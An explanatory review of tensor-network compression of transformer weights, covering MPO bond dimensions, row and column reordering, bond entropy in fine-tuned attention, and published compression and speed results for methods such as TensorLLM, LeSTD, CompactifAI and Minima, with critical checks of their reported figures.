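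The full tensor is also very large. For a text of 128 tokens and a model dimension of 768, it has about 9.7 billion entries, many times the number of weights in BERT-Base. Computing it without filling the GPU's memory takes one forward pass for each coordinate of each token, or 98,304 passes here. Atad and colleagues avoided this by computing only the slice for a single output token, about 75 million entries, and used only models of around a billion parameters and texts of moderate length. Golden also computed the map for only one output vector at a time, and applied the method to models as large as a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B.

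## What does the bond dimension of a weight matrix measure?

The exact forms above use indices that attention already has, such as the token, the head and the stream coordinate. A single weight matrix has only a row and a column index. To write it as a matrix product operator (MPO), we first have to create more indices by splitting the row and column numbers into digits, and the bond dimensions depend on how we split them.

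### What a truncated MPO keeps

The algorithm that produces an MPO through repeated SVDs is called TT-SVD. After the reshaping into digits, each SVD splits off one tensor, keeps the $\chi_n$ largest singular values at bond $n$ and passes the remainder to the next SVD. Javanmard, Pandit and Mardani (2026) apply this algorithm to a small transformer in *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition*.

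Let $\sigma_{n,r}$ be the $r$-th singular value of $W$ when its indices are grouped on either side of bond $n$. The MPO $\widehat W$ with $N$ tensors then satisfies

$$\lVert W - \widehat W \rVert_F^2 \;\le\; \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} \sum_{r > \chi_n} \sigma_{n,r}^2.$$

The squared errors add because the part each truncation discards is orthogonal to the part it keeps. Any MPO with the same bond dimensions has an error at least as large as that from truncating any single bond. The bound therefore also implies that the error of TT-SVD is at most $\sqrt{N-1}$ times the smallest achievable error, or 1.41 times for three tensors.

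If we cut a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix into a $10 \times 10$ grid of blocks, each $100 \times 100$, the first bond dimension is the number of linearly independent blocks. If we cut the matrix into 10,000 blocks of size $10 \times 10$, the second bond dimension is the number of these smaller blocks that are linearly independent.

In this picture, an MPO with bonds of dimension 20 takes 44,000 numbers, against 1,000,000 for the full matrix. Every large block is a mixture of the same 20 large blocks, which takes $100 \times 20 = 2{,}000$ coefficients. Each of those 20 blocks consists of 100 small blocks, and each small block is a mixture of the same 20 patterns, which takes $20 \times 100 \times 20 = 40{,}000$ coefficients. The patterns take another $20 \times 100 = 2{,}000$ numbers. The MPO is accurate if the blocks of the matrix are close to mixtures of this kind.

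A matrix of independent random numbers compresses poorly. Its 100 singular values at the first bond are nearly equal, so keeping 20 of them retains only about 23% of the squared norm, and the second truncation leaves about 6%. This is a useful baseline for trained weights, and it conflicts with figures from Javanmard and colleagues, who report an average relative error of only 0.34 at bond dimension 4 for the layers of a randomly initialised model. For the $128 \times 128$ attention matrices in that model, split as they describe, the four largest of 64 singular values would hold at most about 14% of the squared norm if the entries were independent. The relative error would then be at least 0.93, but the largest they report for any layer is 0.42, so either the matrices were not random or the reported errors are wrong.

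### Bond dimension is not matrix rank

Hamreras and colleagues point out that a full-rank matrix can have small bonds and a low-rank matrix large ones. Four-by-four matrices are enough to show both. Number the rows and columns 00, 01, 10 and 11, so that each number has two digits with two values each. An MPO then has two tensors and one bond, and its bond dimension is the ordinary rank of the rearranged matrix

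$$\widetilde W_{(i_1 j_1),(i_2 j_2)} = W_{(i_1 i_2),(j_1 j_2)}.$$

Each row of $\widetilde W$ is one of the four $2 \times 2$ blocks of $W$, written out as a line. For the identity matrix, this gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widetilde W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two diagonal blocks are equal and the other two are zero, so $\widetilde W$ has rank 1. The identity has rank 4 and bond dimension 1.

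Now let $W = u v^{\top}$ be a rank-one matrix. Let $U$ be the $2 \times 2$ matrix with rows $(u_1, u_2)$ and $(u_3, u_4)$, and let $V$ be the same reshaping of $v$. Then $\widetilde W_{(i_1 j_1),(i_2 j_2)} = U_{i_1 i_2} V_{j_1 j_2}$. This is the Kronecker product of $U$ and $V$, the matrix in which every entry of $U$ is replaced by a copy of $V$ scaled by that entry. Its rank is the rank of $U$ times the rank of $V$. For generic vectors both ranks are 2, so the bond dimension is 4. It is smaller only when $u_1 u_4 = u_2 u_3$ or $v_1 v_4 = v_2 v_3$. With $u = v = (1,0,0,1)$, the two matrices above change places, so $W$ has ones in its four corners and $\widetilde W$ is the identity.

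| Matrix | Rank | Bond dimension | Numbers in low-rank form | Numbers in MPO form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| $uv^{\top}$ with generic $u$, $v$ | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |

The full matrix has 16 entries, so in each case one method halves the storage and the other doubles it.

At realistic sizes, a matrix can still have low rank and a large bond dimension. If each index of a $768 \times 768$ matrix splits as $24 \times 32$, the largest possible bond dimension is 576, and a generic rank-one matrix reaches it. The QK matrix of a GPT-2 attention head has rank at most 64, but this doesn't usefully limit its bond dimension.

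With two tensors, the bond dimension is the smallest number of Kronecker products that add up to the matrix. Tarasov and colleagues call this the Kronecker rank and stress that it depends on the chosen factor shapes as well as the matrix. Hamreras and colleagues describe bonds as measuring "spatial" correlations between weights arranged in a many-dimensional cube. That is a fair description, but the digits of a weight's row and column indices determine its position in the cube, so the correlations are meaningful only if those positions are.

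### The order of rows and columns

The order of coordinates in the residual stream is arbitrary, unlike the order of pixels in an image, where neighbouring pixels correspond to neighbouring places. If we swap coordinates 2 and 4 on both the input and output sides of the matrix with ones in its four corners, the vector $(1,0,0,1)$ becomes $(1,1,0,0)$ and the four ones move into the top-left block. The bond dimension falls from 4 to 1. If we relabel every other matrix in the model the same way, the model computes exactly what it did before.

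The stream can also be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues observed. Training may still single out particular axes, because common optimisers such as Adam scale each coordinate's update separately and layer normalisation learns a separate gain for each coordinate. But even then, training does not put the axes in a meaningful order. The imposed digits might group coordinates 1 to 12, for example, though nothing in training makes those twelve belong together.

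Indirect evidence comes from classifiers that read a network's weights to detect hidden backdoors. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) notes that training is as likely to produce one arrangement of units as another. Sorting the entries of each weight tensor, which discards their positions, greatly helped the classifier on models trained from separate random starts but slightly hurt it on models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. The positions therefore carried some information when models shared a starting point but were mostly noise otherwise.

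Rotary position encoding does give the head coordinates of queries and keys a meaningful order. Each pair of coordinates has a rotation speed, and the pairs are normally stored from fastest to slowest, so a digit that splits this index at least separates fast pairs from slow ones. The residual-stream index of the same matrix has no comparable order.

### What reordering gains

If the order of the rows and columns is arbitrary, one can look for a better order before decomposing the matrix. In *TQCompressor*, Abronin, Naumov and colleagues (2024) permute the rows and columns so that a Kronecker product fits the matrix well. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the Kronecker product by an SVD and matching the rows of the weight matrix to the rows of the fit. For the matching it uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total mismatch. It matches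 the columns in the same way. Storing each permutation takes only one number per row or column.

One study compressed GPT-2 small from 124 to 81 million parameters and retrained it on 3.1% of a web-text corpus, with the original model as teacher. The study measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Test text | Original | Kronecker, no permutation | Kronecker with permutation |
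|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-2 | 24.65 | 32.81 | 32.25 |
| Wikitext-103 | 29.16 | 40.97 | 40.28 |
| Lambada | 45.27 | 67.62 | 64.72 |

Permutation consistently recovered a small part of the quality lost to compression, between 6% and 13%. This is weak evidence about attention, because Abronin and colleagues left the attention layers uncompressed after finding that compression damaged them most. The factor shapes they chose also limited what reordering could do. In the feed-forward layers, the second Kronecker factor has one row and two columns, so each pair of neighbouring columns becomes two multiples of a single column. Reordering the columns can improve the fit by putting similar ones side by side, but reordering the rows cannot improve it.

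Koike-Akino, Liu and Wang (2026), in *EinSort*, allow a different column order in every row. Their smallest example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping the two entries of the second row changes the singular values from 3 and 1 to $\sqrt{10}$ and 0, so the rank drops from 2 to 1. Sorting all the entries of a value matrix from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, made it almost rank one.

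Low rank after sorting is no evidence of structure in the weights, although they describe it as discovering hidden structure. Their own theorems show that independent uniform random numbers, sorted and laid out row by row, approach a matrix of rank three or less, and that sorting within each row brings a broad class of random matrices close to rank one. Sorting moves the information into the permutation. For a $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrix, the full permutation takes about 18.6 bits per entry, more than the 16 bits of the original number.

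To save space, the method shares one permutation across several slices of a tensor. Most of the language-model tests compress the KV cache instead of the weights. For Qwen3-1.7B at 50% compression, plain SVD gave a perplexity of 60.0. The best shared permutation alone gave 51.6, but most of the permutations tried did worse than plain SVD. The perplexity reached 33.2 only after Koike-Akino and colleagues also stored the sign of every number separately and removed redundant gauge parameters. The permutation and signs together add about 2.4 bits per entry.

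The method did much better on the weights of a robot-control model. At a stated compression rate of 0.1, the robot succeeded in 92.4% of trials, compared with 93.6% for the original model and 26.3% for the best low-rank baseline. This is a strong practical result, but it does not show that the weights were close to low rank in any order the model uses.

Koike-Akino and colleagues also argue that TQCompressor's permutations should bring no benefit, because reordering whole rows and columns leaves the singular values unchanged. This is true of the matrix's ordinary singular values, but a Kronecker or MPO fit depends on the singular values at a bond, which reordering can change. For example, reordering the rows and columns of the four-corner matrix reduces its bond dimension from 4 to 1.

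### Entropy at a bond

Trained matrices are noisy, so almost none of the singular values at a bond are exactly zero, and the exact bond dimension is usually the largest possible. Quantum physicists use a softer count. Turn the squared singular values at a bond into fractions that add up to one, and compute their entropy:

$$p_r = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sum_s \sigma_s^2}, \qquad S = -\sum_r p_r \log p_r.$$

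The entropy $S$ is 0 if only one singular value is nonzero, and $\log D$ if $D$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In the example above, the identity has entropy 0 at its bond and the four-corner matrix has entropy $\log 4$. $e^S$ can be read as an effective number of singular values.

For a quantum state, $S$ measures the entanglement between the particles on the two sides of the bond. If $S$ stays small however long the chain becomes, the state follows an area law, and a chain with modest bond dimensions usually describes it well. If $S$ grows in proportion to the number of particles on the smaller side, as it does for random states, the state follows a volume law, and the bond dimensions must grow exponentially with that number.

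Entropy is a poor guide to how many singular values of a weight matrix to keep. Suppose one singular value carries half of the squared norm and a thousand equal ones share the rest. The effective number of singular values computed from the entropy is then about 63, but keeping the 63 largest still loses 47% of the squared norm. The error bound for TT-SVD uses the discarded singular values directly, and these come from the same SVD used to compute the entropy.

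### Entropy in fine-tuned attention weights

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measured this entropy in attention layers. They stress that the models are classical and that the comparison with quantum systems is purely mathematical. Their main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a sample of 5,000 instruction-following examples. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that freezes the original matrix and learns only a low-rank update

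$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} B A,$$

where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ sets the scale. They computed the entropy of the updates to the query and value matrices, with $r = 256$ and $\alpha = 16$ as the default.

The chain in this study has all the row digits before all the column digits, so it is not an MPO. A $2{,}048 \times 2{,}048$ update becomes 22 two-valued indices. The entropy rose almost linearly from both ends, as it does for a random matrix, but dipped near the middle. Chen and colleagues call this dip the "entanglement valley". It deepened during LoRA training with $\alpha = 16$ but gradually became shallower during full fine-tuning, where it almost disappeared for the value matrices.

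Chen and colleagues prove in an appendix that the valley comes from the rank limit of LoRA. In this layout, the middle bond separates all the rows from all the columns, so its singular values are the ordinary singular values of $\Delta W$. A LoRA update of rank 256 has at most 256 nonzero singular values, which caps the entropy at $\log 256 \approx 5.5$, while a full-rank update could reach $\log 2{,}048 \approx 7.6$. The valley therefore reflects matrix rank, which an ordinary SVD shows just as well. At bonds well away from the middle, where the invented digits matter, the entropy was close to its maximum. The detailed distribution of singular values differed from that of random matrices, so the updates were not pure noise, but using the digits revealed little structure that a short chain could exploit.

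The entropies also did not track performance. At suitable learning rates, LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same test loss but had clearly different entropy profiles. LoRA runs with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 64$ also ended with similar losses but different entropies.

Chen and colleagues looked for the reason in the attention patterns, the token-by-token matrices that the softmax produces. The entropy of these patterns was low and barely changed with training or with moderate values of $\alpha$, although it jumped in several heads at $\alpha = 4{,}096$. They compare this to the "no-hair" theorem, by which a black hole hides almost everything about the matter that formed it, and propose that attention smooths away the differences between updates. A simpler explanation is that lightly fine-tuning a trained model barely changes its attention patterns. It is also unclear whether learning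 produces the low entropy. Chen and colleagues derive that the entropy of randomly initialised attention grows only with the logarithm of the text length, and removing the mask that hides later tokens raised the entropy substantially in some heads.

Even if the entropy were stable, the patterns could differ. A head in which every token attends only to itself moves no information between tokens, while a head in which every token attends to the one before it is the first half of an induction circuit. On a text of 1,024 tokens, their entropies between rows and columns are 6.931 and 6.930.

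Two weight matrices can have the same singular values at every bond but opposite effects. An OV matrix equal to the identity copies a token's vector into the output, while its negative subtracts that vector. Conversely, relabelling the coordinates of the residual stream can change the entropy at an MPO bond from $\log 4$ to 0 without changing what the model does. Connecting a bond to function requires truncating it and measuring how the model's output changes.

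## How much have tensor networks compressed the attention weights of trained models?

Published compression rates for attention weights range from 1.1 to 247. The highest rate comes from one layer of one model on one dataset. When researchers compress the attention weights of every layer without further training, most models still work well with about 60% of those weights. Below that, their predictions get worse quickly.

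### TensorLLM: one subspace for all heads

Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compress all the attention weights of a layer together in *TensorLLM*. They conjecture that the heads of a layer do different work within one shared subspace, so a single set of factors should work for all of them. One of their test models is GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, 16 heads of size 256 in each layer and stream vectors of 4,096 numbers.

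1. Cut the query, key, value and transposed output matrices into one $4{,}096 \times 256$ block per head.
2. Stack the four blocks of each head, and then stack the heads. The result is a $4{,}096 \times 256 \times 4 \times 16$ tensor with 67.1 million entries.
3. Approximate it by a Tucker decomposition that leaves the head mode alone:
$$W_{abth} \approx \sum_{p=1}^{R_1}\sum_{q=1}^{R_2}\sum_{s=1}^{R_3} G_{pqsh}\; U^{(1)}_{ap}\, U^{(2)}_{bq}\, U^{(3)}_{ts}.$$
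Here $a$ is the stream coordinate, $b$ the coordinate within the head, $t$ the type of matrix and $h$ the head. All heads share the three factor matrices, and each head keeps its own slice of the core $G$.
4. Fit the factors one at a time, each by an SVD with the others held fixed, to minimise the squared error in the weights. This takes no text and no retraining.

The compressed layer stores $4{,}096R_1 + 256R_2 + 4R_3 + 16R_1R_2R_3$ numbers. The second factor is the most doubtful part of the design because gauge freedom leaves one head's coordinates unrelated to another's.

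Gu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, LLaMA-2 7B and the small encoder RoBERTa. The table gives their results for the two larger models, before and after compression. Loss is the negative log-probability of the correct token, so lower is better.

| Model and dataset | Compression of one layer's attention | Accuracy (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, HotPotQA | 247.3 | 19.6 → 20.2 | 3.40 → 4.49 |
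| GPT-J, FEVER | 14.7 | 50.2 → 58.9 | 1.24 → 1.02 |
| GPT-J, Bios Profession | 74.7 | 75.6 → 81.2 | 4.64 → 4.57 |
| GPT-J, WikidataQA | 46.8 | 51.8 → 68.8 | 3.52 → 2.63 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, HotPotQA | 3.54 | 16.5 → 18.4 | 3.15 → 9.80 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, FEVER | 3.54 | 59.3 → 66.8 | 1.02 → 1.01 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, Bios Profession | 3.54 | 85.0 → 86.6 | 4.19 → 4.54 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, WikidataQA | 5.81 | 59.5 → 60.4 | 4.19 → 2.38 |

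The abstract's figure of "up to ∼250 times" comes from the first row. It covers only one layer's attention weights, because Gu and colleagues compressed one layer at a time. Those weights went from 67.1 million numbers to about 271,000, but the other 27 layers were unchanged, so the whole model shrank by about 1.1%. Compressing one layer's attention weights by 3.54 times in LLaMA-2 7B removes about 0.7% of that model.

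The two rates don't conflict, because both are by-products of a search for accuracy and neither measures how far the model can be compressed. Gu and colleagues found that each dataset needed its own settings, and GPT-J's compression rate ranges from 15 to 247 depending on the dataset. The median rate over all twelve combinations of model and dataset is 4.8.

The highest compression rate leaves the layer only 271,000 numbers. Each column of the first factor takes 4,096 of them, so there can be at most 66 columns. All 16 heads must then read from and write to the same 66 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional stream. Perhaps that layer's attention hardly matters for HotPotQA. Deleting it would test this, but Gu and colleagues don't report trying it.

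### Does compression improve reasoning?

Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations. Gu and colleagues conclude that their method improves reasoning by removing noise from the weights. The idea comes from LASER, an earlier method that truncates the SVD of individual matrices, mostly in feed-forward layers.

The tasks involve little reasoning. HotPotQA and WikidataQA ask short factual questions, and an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the generated text. Bios Profession asks for a person's occupation, given a biography and ten options. FEVER asks whether a claim is true or false, and GPT-J's original accuracy of 50.2% is about chance. A model that favours one of those two answers can gain accuracy just by losing that bias.

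Loss increased in four of the twelve cases. It is hard to call LLaMA-2 7B less noisy on HotPotQA, where accuracy rose by two points but loss rose by 6.65, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 770.

The gains do not depend much on tensors either. On WikidataQA, LASER raised GPT-J's accuracy to 65.9% by truncating one feed-forward matrix. The best evidence that the joint tensor matters comes from the same dataset, where compressing only one of the query, key, value or output weights left accuracy between 48.8% and 51.0%, while compressing all four together gave 68.8%. But this gain came from choosing a layer and a set of ranks for one task, and Gu and colleagues do not show that a single compressed model improves across tasks.

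Compressing the attention in every layer lowered accuracy on a harder test. *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that measured entropy in fine-tuned weights) compared seven methods of compressing the attention of whole models, including its own method, FTC, and a Tucker method modelled on TensorLLM. With 40% of the attention weights left, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that take several steps, fell from 43.5% to 10% under FTC and to 4% or less under each of the other six methods.

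### The ceiling on attention-only compression

Even perfect compression of attention leaves most of a model untouched. If attention weights make up a share $s$ of the parameters and a method shrinks them $c$ times, the whole model shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - s + s/c}.$$

In Llama-3-8B, attention holds 1.34 billion of the 8.03 billion parameters, so $s$ is 16.7%. Shrinking the attention weights 6.4 times makes the whole model only 1.16 times smaller, and shrinking them 247 times makes it 1.20 times smaller, which to two decimal places is the same as removing them entirely.

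The limit varies between models. The shares below come from Chen and colleagues, and the last two columns follow from the formula.

| Model | Share of attention weights | Whole-model shrinkage with 20% of them kept | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 32.2% | 1.35 | 1.47 |
| GPT-J-6B | 31.1% | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.5% | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.7% | 1.15 | 1.20 |
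| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8% | 1.09 | 1.12 |

The first two models use an older design that gives every head its own keys and values. The other four share keys and values between heads, which already removes much of the redundancy that an attention compressor could exploit. TensorLLM tested its method only on models with the older design, so its results overstate what the method could save in a newer one.

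### LeSTD: a sparse core

In a Tucker form, the core can take more space than the factors. Suppose we compress the attention weights of a GPT-J layer with bonds of dimension 1,024, 128 and 4. The factors then contain 4.2 million numbers and the core contains 8.4 million, in total 5.3 times fewer than in the original weights.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LeSTD*, keep TensorLLM's shared factors and set most entries of the core to zero. To check whether heads share a subspace, they first measured how much of one head's weights could be reproduced from the main directions of another's, using OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2 7B. Heads in the same layer overlapped more than heads in different layers, but one head's main directions still fell well short of reproducing the other heads in its layer. This supports some sharing, but much less than a single subspace common to all heads.

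With the factor matrices fixed, the best Tucker core with $k$ nonzero entries keeps the $k$ entries that are largest in absolute value. This is because the columns of each factor matrix are perpendicular unit vectors, which makes the terms of the Tucker sum perpendicular to one another, so setting a core entry $g$ to zero raises the squared error by exactly $g^2$. Li and colleagues remove entries in small batches and refit the remaining ones after each batch. As they acknowledge, the refit returns the original values in exact arithmetic, so it only guards against rounding errors.

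The method uses no text and no healing (further training to recover lost quality). Chen and colleagues later tested their own adaptation, which stacks the query, key and value heads in one tensor and compresses the output matrix separately so that it also works on models with shared keys and values. The two sets of perplexities on Wikitext-2 differ widely.

| Attention weights kept | GPT-J, Li and colleagues | GPT-J, Chen and colleagues | Llama-2-13B, Li and colleagues | Llama-2-13B, Chen and colleagues |
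|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.86 | 8.86 | 4.88 | 4.89 |
| 80% | 8.92 | 8.99 | 6.98 | 4.92 |
| 60% | 9.51 | 9.93 | 7.93 | 5.13 |
| 40% | 49.56 | 10.31 | 11.94 | 5.72 |
| 20% | 80.37 | 17.47 | 13.99 | 9.79 |

The different arrangement of the weights may explain some of the difference, but a fivefold gap for GPT-J at 40% is surprising, especially since Chen and colleagues say they first checked their code against the published GPT-J results. Until the gap is explained, the safest conclusion is that both versions of LeSTD harm GPT-J only a little at 60% but clearly harm it at 20%.

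Heavy compression harms newer models more. With 20% of the attention weights left, the adapted LeSTD raised perplexity from 6.1 to 20.8 for Llama-3-8B, from 6.9 to 107 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.3 to 146 for Mistral-7B. Sharing subspaces may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues cite *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) for evidence that overly restrictive shared subspaces can miss the variety in modern models.

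FTC does considerably better. It also shares Tucker factors across heads and uses a sparse core, but it runs sample text through the model and counts errors more heavily when they change the layer's output on that text. Llama-3-8B's perplexity rose from 6.14 to 6.64 when FTC kept 60% of the attention weights, and to 10.44 when it kept 20%. These figures somewhat understate the loss, because the sample text came from the training part of Wikitext-2, the same collection as the test text. Removing 80% of the attention weights is a poor trade, since it makes the model only 13.4% smaller while raising perplexity by 70% and eliminating almost all of its accuracy on GSM8K.

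### CompactifAI: all layers, then healing

Compressing only the attention weights limits how much a model can shrink, so a method has to compress the feed-forward layers as well to go further. Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues (2024), in *CompactifAI*, compressed both in LLaMA-2 7B with matrix product operators (MPOs). Most of them work at Multiverse Computing, which sells the method.

They first compressed individual layers to different bond dimensions and measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Early layers were sensitive to compression, and they advise against shrinking these below half their size. Many layers from the middle onwards could shrink to about 10% of their size without much loss. The last feed-forward matrix of each block was also sensitive, and they recommend leaving it uncompressed. They then replaced the chosen matrices with truncated MPOs and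 retrained the model to recover accuracy, using less than one pass over three chat datasets on eight GPUs.

| Version | Parameters | Size | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 7B | 27.1 GB | 46.4 | 80.6 | 23.1 |
| Original, 4-bit | 7B | 3.4 GB | 45.5 | 79.3 | 22.4 |
| MPO, 16-bit | 2.1B | 4.1 GB | 45.3 | 77.9 | 22.6 |
| MPO, rest in 4-bit | 2.1B | 2.1 GB | 44.2 | 76.5 | 17.7 |

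The headline claim is a 93% reduction in memory, from 27.1 to 2.1 GB, or about 13 times. A factor of 2 comes from storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, which is normal practice for running such models. The MPOs contribute a factor of 3.3, and quantising the remaining layers to 4 bits contributes another factor of 2. Quantising the original model to 4 bits without MPOs gives 3.4 GB, with better scores on all three tests in the table. The 2.1 GB model loses 4 points on HellaSwag and more than 5 on GSM8K, which is worse than the "2% - 3%" loss given in the abstract.

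A 70% cut in parameters with such small losses would still be impressive, and it is much more than any of the attention-only methods achieved without healing. But it is unclear how much of the result comes from the MPOs and how much from the healing. Tomut and colleagues also trained the original model on the same amount of data to compare training times, but they don't report its accuracy afterwards, or any results for a smaller ordinary model with the same training. It is also unclear which data they used for healing. The main text lists chat datasets, while a caption refers to "MMLU data used for healing the tensorized models". If the healing included MMLU questions, the MMLU score is weak evidence of what the compressed weights had kept.

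Tomut and colleagues don't report a compression rate for attention alone. The file sizes imply that they replaced about 5.3 billion parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers with about 0.7 billion in MPO form, a factor of 7 to 8.

*Saten* (2025), which adds a sparse correction to a tensor-train approximation, states that low-rank tensor compression of pretrained language models "has not yet been successfully reported". However, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026), Ren and colleagues compressed the smaller model BERT-base in 2022. They stacked the weight matrices of all its layers into one tensor and used a Tucker decomposition to reduce 86 million parameters to 1.9 million. Like CompactifAI, this compression covers more than the attention weights.

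### The 2026 studies: Minima and PicoGPT

In *Minima*, Kozyrev and Maiboroda (2026), both of Minima AI, aimed for a more modest reduction. They compressed Qwen3-32B in three steps.

1. A small neural network predicts how sensitive each patch of a weight matrix is, using statistics such as its singular values. It learns this from trial compressions of a limited set of patches.
2. Each patch that tolerates compression gets a Tucker decomposition, a tensor train or a tensor ring, which is a chain with its two ends joined. Sensitive patches stay as they are or change only slightly.
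3. A few thousand training steps heal the model on general text and a small set of test-like tasks.

The model shrank from 32.0 to 20.8 billion parameters, a factor of 1.54, and peak memory fell from 64 to 40 GiB. Perplexity rose from 8.3 to 8.5, and each of the three benchmark scores fell by less than one point.

The benchmark scores need checking, however. Kozyrev and Maiboroda report 23.0% on GSM8K for the original Qwen3-32B, while Chen and colleagues measured 88.5% for the same model. Prompting can change this score a lot, but a 65-point gap is extreme. Kozyrev and Maiboroda's baseline scores of 80.5 on HellaSwag and 23.0 on GSM8K also nearly match the 80.55 and 23.05 that Tomut and colleagues report for LLaMA-2 7B, a much weaker model. If the baseline is wrong, we can't tell how much the compression reduced quality.

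Javanmard and colleagues replaced every linear layer in PicoGPT, in attention and elsewhere, with an MPO. PicoGPT has four layers and about a million parameters, and predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. Their main results come from models trained in MPO form from random starting weights, although the paper's title includes the word "compressing". They also wrote code to compress a trained model and fine-tune it, but left a fuller comparison for later.

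| Model | Parameters | Accuracy on the next character |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matrices | 1,020,224 | 52.8% |
| MPO, bond dimension 32 | 408,832 | 52.4% |
| MPO, bond dimension 16 | 191,872 | 51.6% |
| MPO, bond dimension 8 | 110,592 | 46.8% |
| MPO, bond dimension 4 | 78,336 | 36.8% |

At bond dimension 16, the model is 5.3 times smaller and loses 1.2 points. Each row comes from a single training run, and the table doesn't include an ordinary model with 190,000 parameters, which might have done about as well on such a small task. The results are therefore weak evidence for MPOs, and no evidence about whether a trained model's weights can be written as MPOs.

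### Does a smaller model run faster?

Compression is useful by itself when a model does not fit in memory, but the people who run models usually want speed as well. Tarasov and colleagues propose a measure, $\rho_{\text{gap}}$, of the gap between the two. In its simplest form it is the ratio

$$\rho_{\text{gap}} = \frac{\text{bytes before} \,/\, \text{bytes after}}{\text{speed after} \,/\, \text{speed before}}.$$

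The value is 1 if the model became faster by the same factor as it became smaller, and larger if it sped up by a smaller factor than it shrank.

The first obstacle for an MPO is the arithmetic needed to multiply it by a vector. In the earlier example, three tensors with bonds of dimension 20 represent a $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix using 44,000 numbers instead of a million. To multiply this matrix by one vector, we contract the tensors with the vector in turn.

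1. The first tensor takes 200,000 multiplications and turns the 1,000 numbers of the vector into 20,000.
2. The second takes 4,000,000 multiplications and again produces 20,000 numbers.
3. The third takes 200,000 multiplications and produces the 1,000 numbers of the result.

The total is 4.4 million multiplications, compared with 1 million for the full matrix, even though the MPO is 23 times smaller. An ordinary low-rank factorisation of the same size as the MPO would need only 44,000. Rebuilding the full matrix from the MPO takes 24 million multiplications, so once the model processes eight or more tokens together, rebuilding the matrix and multiplying as usual takes fewer multiplications than using the MPO directly. The PicoGPT code rebuilds the matrix on every pass, so it saves neither memory nor time when the model runs.

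GPUs add to the problem because they are fastest on large matrix multiplications, and a chain replaces one of these with several small ones that must run one after another. Each step can also require launching a separate GPU program and rearranging data in memory. Kozyrev and Maiboroda warn that for these reasons a simple implementation can be slower than the original layer even when it does less arithmetic. They wrote their own GPU programs, which merge several contractions into one step and keep the small tensors next to each other in memory.

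Compressed weights can speed up text generation for a single user, even if they require more arithmetic, because the GPU spends much of its time reading weights from memory. This advantage shrinks as more users share the GPU. In the example above, each intermediate step produces 20,000 numbers per token, so processing 50 tokens at once produces a million, as many as the full matrix contains.

Shared Tucker factors are easier to run than MPOs. The model multiplies the stream by the first factor once and uses the result for the queries, keys and values of every head. For the GPT-J layer with bonds of 1,024, 128 and 4, this reduces the multiplications per token from 67 million to about 19 million, a factor of 3.6, while storage falls by a factor of 5.3. LeSTD's sparse core lowers the count further, but its zeros fall in irregular places, which GPUs handle poorly. With standard software, Li and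 colleagues measured up to 40% more tokens per second for LeSTD than for TensorLLM. Their speed charts include only compressed models, so they give no speedup over the original model and no value for $\rho_{\text{gap}}$.

In *A Hamiltonian-Inspired Local-Operator Ansatz for Slimming Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compress weight matrices with a method that reduces storage more than arithmetic. They write a matrix as a sum of overlapping tensors, each of which acts on only some of the digits of the index. For a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix with four such tensors, storage falls by a factor of 16 but arithmetic by only a factor of 2, because the model applies each tensor again for every value of the remaining digits. They replaced 17 of the 32 blocks of LLaMA-2 7B with compressed versions and retrained them. The resulting model had 46.8% fewer parameters and lost 2.8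 points on MMLU, but its estimated arithmetic fell by only 17.5%.

Tomut and colleagues found that the MPO versions of LLaMA-2 7B took half as long to train and 25% less time to run. The 16-bit version is 6.6 times smaller than the original and at best about 1.33 times faster, so $\rho_{\text{gap}}$ is about 5. They attribute the speedup to moving fewer numbers between processors in their eight-GPU setup. The gain may not carry over to other hardware, because the 27 GB original has to be split across GPUs of this type, while the 4 GB version fits on one. Some of the speedup may also come from lower precision, which usually saves time by itself, since the table of model versions lists the original at 32 bits.

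For Minima, the speed figures are in tokens per second for each request, on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

| Version | One request | 50 requests in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 40 | 34 |
| Compressed and healed, with custom GPU programs | 50 | 44 |
| The same with speculative decoding | 75 | 53 |

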